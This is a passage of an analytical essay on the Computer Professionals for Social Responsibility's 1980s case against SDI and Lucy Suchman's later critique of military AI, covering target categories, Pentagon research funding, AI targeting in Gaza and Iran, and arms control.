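Finn and DuPont conclude that the early group made moral arguments on technical grounds. In their account, its members thought professionals had a duty to tell the public what computers could not do, even when this meant losing work. This describes the case against SDI better than "technical" or "moral" alone. The evidence was about software, but the conclusion also relied on a principle the group seldom stated, that nobody should stake millions of lives on a machine they have no good reason to trust.

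Finn and DuPont attribute to early CPSR the view that technologies carry values of their own and shape society accordingly. The argument against SDI doesn't require this view. Parnas accepted the argument's main steps but still thought that some weapons could be good in the right hands.

Finn and DuPont are more persuasive about the limits of the group's position. CPSR's members spoke as an elite who knew best, and Finn and DuPont believe that this later led the group towards technocracy, or government by experts. It also narrowed what the members meant by responsibility. Many workers in Silicon Valley's chip factories were immigrant women who handled toxic chemicals. For them, responsible computing would have included safe working conditions and clean water, which the argument about whether missile-defence software would work did not address.

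## How does Suchman's later criticism of military AI continue or depart from the 1980s arguments?

Suchman still argues, as she did with Ornstein and Smith in 1984, that machines fail in situations nobody specified in advance, that AI's promoters promise too much, and that military money steers research. In her later work she also questions American militarism itself, including weapons that do exactly what their users want, whereas the 1985 article did not object to "military projects as such".

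### An early interest and a long gap

Suchman told Hendrix in 2021 that she had "been involved with this since the 1980s". She described SDI, Strategic Computing and the founding of CPSR as "the beginning of my interest in these things", and said Strategic Computing was "very similar to many of the things that are going on today". She also said that coming of age during the Vietnam War had shaped her, so her opposition to US militarism probably began before CPSR existed.

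Her other account from that year differs slightly. In Gross and Suchman, she says that moving from PARC to Lancaster University let her "return to an early interest in anti-militarism as a focus". The two accounts are consistent if she kept following military computing after she left CPSR's board but researched other subjects. Her curriculum vitae supports this. From 1989 to 2000 she headed PARC's Work Practice and Technology research area, which studied people at work and designed systems with them, including a prototype document system for civil engineers at California's transport department. She told Women of IxD that participatory design had given her a "proactive alternative agenda" after years as a critic.

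By the late 1990s Xerox wanted quicker returns from its researchers, and Suchman's manager accused her of being "resistant to change". She later joined the sociology department at Lancaster, which had specialists in feminist theory and the social study of science and technology.

Suchman discussed CPSR in public again in October 2025, in a conversation about AI with Terry Winograd at Stanford. According to the announcement, Bay Area Science's *Generative Frictions* (2025), they would revisit the group's formation and its "significance for contemporary global and national politics".

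### The old circle in a new report

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report. Suchman responded with an essay, *Six Unexamined Premises*, which questioned the commission's assumptions that security comes from military dominance and dominance from AI, that it was independent despite being full of technology executives, and that "AI" names one coherent technology. She also questioned whether an arms race with China was simply a fact, whether AI's weaknesses were a reason to spend more on it, and whether autonomous weapons were inevitable.

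The commission had warned that AI would cut the time for military decisions from minutes to seconds. Suchman told Hendrix that this was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the commission's answer to automation that speeds up war was more automation. She, Ornstein and Smith had found almost the same circular reasoning in DARPA's 1983 plan. The 1985 article went no further than calling the problem political, but in 2021 she proposed a more definite remedy, agreements between countries to slow war down and leave time for negotiation.

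Suchman also still objects to inflated claims about AI. In 1985 she and her two co-authors accused researchers of redefining words like "reasoning" to fit their programs. In 2021 she called AI "largely a marketing term" for data analysis. She recalled that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, struggled to define AI at a press conference and fell back on the example of Netflix and Amazon recommendations. She pointed out that those companies have endless, neatly formatted data and that a bad film suggestion harms nobody.

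Parts of this criticism have held up better than others. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman called AI "a largely speculative field". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that by 2026 US Central Command was using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the war with Iran. The model ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform from the contractor Palantir. Military AI is no longer largely speculative, though this use doesn't prove that the system chose its targets well.

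### Closed worlds and open wars

Suchman now argues mainly that AI needs a closed world, a setting in which everything that matters has been specified in advance, and that war is not such a setting. She takes the term from the historian Paul Edwards, who used it in 1996 for the Cold War dream of containing and controlling everything by computer. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman (2022) applies it to the Pentagon's plans for a complete, real-time picture of every battlefield. Military writers often describe decisions as a loop in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts. Suchman objects that this model treats the ambiguity of events on the ground as noise around a clear signal.

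Suchman told the AI Now Institute that robots have done best where engineers have rebuilt the surroundings to suit them, as on assembly lines and in Amazon's warehouses, and that even there people fill the gaps. She worries that armies will try something similar with soldiers. A training simulation meant to prepare troops for the world outside may instead teach them to see only what was in the simulation.

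So far this resembles the argument about directing a friend to your house, in which nobody could list every obstacle beforehand. But Suchman has also objected to the categories used to identify targets. The false alarms in the 1985 article were factual errors, such as mistaking the rising moon for a missile. By contrast, she told Hendrix that "combatant" is not a stable category in the way that "dog" and "cat" are, so adding more labelled pictures won't settle who belongs in it. UT Austin iSchool's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) describes a March 2026 lecture in which she discussed a Pentagon system from the late 2010s. Its developers had trained it on 150,000 images to recognise 38 kinds of target, including an "ISIS pickup truck". She said that anyone can recognise a truck, but nothing about the truck itself makes it an ISIS one.

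Critics of SDI had already made a version of this point in the 1980s. *Algorithmic Warfare* cites Parnas and Brian Smith for the difference between a system that meets its specification and a specification that is right about the world. A list of target types is a specification, and software could apply it perfectly and still direct an attack at the wrong people.

The broader claim that AI works only in closed worlds is harder to defend than it was. In 2021 Suchman said that she was "always looking to be surprised" by developments in AI and robotics, and that nothing had yet changed her argument. Language models now respond sensibly to a huge range of requests that nobody specified in advance. The point about categories still holds, because recognising trucks more accurately doesn't show whose side their drivers are on. It applies less to tanks and incoming missiles, which are military by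 design, so identifying one correctly settles most of what matters about it.

A drone strike in Ukraine in July 2026 shows both problems. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that Russian drones attacking Zaporizhzhia were beyond their operators' control and used AI to find their targets. Their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls it the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. The miscalculation is the kind of failure CPSR warned about. With better navigation, the drone would have reached the canisters instead, but Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as military targets was itself probably a war crime.

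### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Military influence on computer science was a side issue in the 1985 article but is the subject of *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Suchman wrote it with David Gray Widder, who had recently finished a doctorate in software engineering, and Sireesh Gururaja, a computer science student whose own work had some military funding. They started with 46,175 US government funding calls and kept only the PDFs from Department of Defense calls, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

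They made the collection searchable, grouped calls that the department reissued from year to year, and used software to sort passages into forty topics. They used these tools to find documents worth reading closely, not to measure how common each pattern was.

Many academics treat basic research, which is done without a particular use in mind, as morally separate from work on weapons. Widder and colleagues argue that the funding calls undermine this distinction. One fellowship call in 2024 invited "blue sky" research but required it to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. This argument is in tension with the 1985 article, which did not object to the basic technology in DARPA's plan. In the later study, researchers find "shelter" from moral questions in that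 kind of work.

The study also describes a recurring pattern that it calls the "one small problem" caveat. A call praises a technique, then says that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions and asks for more research. In 2021, for example, one call praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games like chess and Go, but said it was unclear whether the method would work on "problems of practical interest". The same year, DARPA sought machine learning that would help vehicles, ships and drone swarms cope with "events not predicted at design time". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had described very nearly the same weakness in dealing with unforeseen events in 1984.

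The caveat is weaker evidence than the study suggests. Any call for research, including one for new cancer drugs, has to name something that doesn't work yet. This becomes suspicious if the same problem keeps coming back after decades of spending, as the problem of unforeseen events has. The study also found that military officials could be sceptical. In a 2018 call, they complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 the calls began to treat deep learning as inevitable, while still listing serious flaws. Widder and colleagues see this as more enthusiasm than the evidence justified, but some of it may have been a reasonable response to real progress.

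The documents also show what the department hoped to buy, but not what researchers did with the money. The study is more convincing on its main claim, that the department and academic researchers influence each other. Officials adopted methods soon after those methods became fashionable in universities, and researchers had reason to describe their interests in military terms. The 1985 article had likewise blamed DARPA's expectations partly on academics who wanted funding.

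### When the weapon does what its users want

CPSR's founders feared an unintended nuclear war, whereas many of the deaths Suchman discusses in her later work resulted from authorised attacks. Early in 2024 she wrote about Habsora, or "the Gospel", a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate targets from surveillance data. She relied on press interviews with Israeli intelligence sources, one of whom described a "mass assassination factory", and on an Israeli military spokesman's statement that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". She concluded that the case for AI targeting had shifted from precision to the speed of destruction.

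The reliability argument is little use against a system like this. If an army wants a long list of targets quickly and the software supplies one, the software is working as intended. Critics have to base their objections on the purpose of the attacks, the law, or the people killed.

Suchman now makes such objections openly. She told Hendrix that, as a US citizen, she did not feel that American global dominance made her more secure, and that militarism might create the hostility it is supposed to guard against. On her Lancaster University page she says she is concerned with "whose bodies are incorporated into military systems", and with what consequences.

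That question comes more from feminist scholarship than from CPSR. Suchman says in the Gross interview that she didn't really identify as a feminist in the 1970s or 1980s, and that Judith Butler and Donna Haraway later influenced her most. One of her earliest feminist papers, written with Brigitte Jordan in 1988, compared high-tech childbirth with office automation. They argued that both ignored the knowledge of people already doing the work. In *Algorithmic Warfare* she also draws on the feminist theorist Karen Barad, who argues that an instrument of observation helps draw the boundaries between the things it seems only to detect. Suchman applies this to drones, whose surveillance networks help determine who counts as an enemy.

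In her research at PARC, Suchman had found that people work out what a situation means as they act in it, and her later criticism of the military's decision loop starts from much the same idea. But she did that research during the years when she helped to run CPSR, so its influence is hard to separate from CPSR's.

Suchman's politics may have changed less than her publications did. If her anti-militarism really was "early", she may have held similar views in 1985 but left them out of an article she co-wrote with two others for a group that preferred to keep its public statements to computing.

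### Could AI make attacks more accurate?

Supporters of military AI can argue that it would spare civilians. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can compare more sources of information than a person can. The US commission wrote that AI promised to perceive, decide and act faster than a human and "with more accuracy".

Suchman answered that there was no evidence for this and that "accuracy" has two meanings. A missile may land exactly where someone aimed it even if that person has misidentified the target. She told Hendrix that only about 2 per cent of those killed in US drone operations were known to be "bad guys". She gave no source for the number, and it doesn't mean that all the others were civilians. Her main point is that the US often didn't know who they were.

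One of her examples is a 2010 American attack that killed 23 unarmed people in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, after a network of drone operators, analysts and troops mistook them for a threat. Another comes from Jon Lindsay, who served with a Navy special operations task force in Iraq and found that its targeting process reinforced what the unit already believed.

These cases show that excellent cameras don't prevent terrible mistakes. They are weaker evidence that automation would make things worse, because people made the mistakes, and a program that checked a planned strike against current records of schools and hospitals might prevent some errors. Suchman would presumably reply that programs contain their users' assumptions about who is dangerous and apply them faster. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from automated systems, and she notes in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*,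 an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that neither the Pentagon nor its allies publish enough information to assess these systems.

In her 2026 lecture, Suchman also discussed that February's bombing of an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 175 people. The building had housed a military facility more than a decade earlier. When the iSchool published its account in April, investigators had not established whether AI had played a part or even whether US forces were responsible, so the bombing was not yet evidence for either side.

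### Would restraint help China?

The other main argument against Suchman is that rivals will build these weapons anyway. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes China as mobilising its industry to become a world-class military power, and examines what is slowing the U.S. military's adoption of AI. The White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI.

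Suchman answers that talk of an arms race helps to create one and benefits people who sell weapons. She also pointed out to Hendrix that the United States spent as much on defence as the next ten countries combined. That is a good reason to doubt that the country is weak overall, but it doesn't show that the country could safely ignore a particular weapon, since cheap drones can do great damage to an army with a much larger budget.

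Her argument is stronger as a case for restraint by both sides. If automation leaves each country less time to think, each could gain from an agreement to slow down, even if neither trusts the other. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, since a drone that needs a human decision may look just like one that doesn't.

### "Avoid the worst"

Suchman has worked for such limits herself. She is a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and has spoken at United Nations events. In 2016 she was on an expert panel at the UN's convention on conventional weapons, according to a Meetup notice for one of her talks. She told Hendrix in 2021 that about thirty countries supported a ban but the United States did not. Moffett writes that by August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross were warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing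 a moral red line".

Yet in the Gross interview Suchman calls arms control "incredibly important but also really limiting", because campaigners have to accept that countries will stay militarised and can only try to "avoid the worst", which for her is automating the choice of targets.

She had a similar difficulty at a workshop of the Defense Innovation Board, which was advising the Pentagon on ethical principles for AI. She says everything she wanted to discuss was "outside of the frame". CPSR had once chosen to keep its own public statements narrow, but at the workshop the organisers set the limits. Suchman worried that taking part in such discussions could lend legitimacy to a project she opposed.

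Microsoft also invited her to be an ethics adviser on a headset it was developing for US infantry. She was tempted by the chance to study the project from inside, but when she asked about the terms, she learned that she could never speak about it publicly. She describes the danger in such roles as becoming an ingredient in the recipe "add a social scientist and stir".

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman accepts that there are "valid reasons" for military forces to exist. She asks for money to go to de-escalation, negotiated settlements and "eventual demilitarization", but does not call for immediate disarmament. A treaty against autonomous weapons would be a much smaller step than demilitarization. For example, it would not forbid attacks like the one that killed 23 people in Uruzgan, where humans chose the target.
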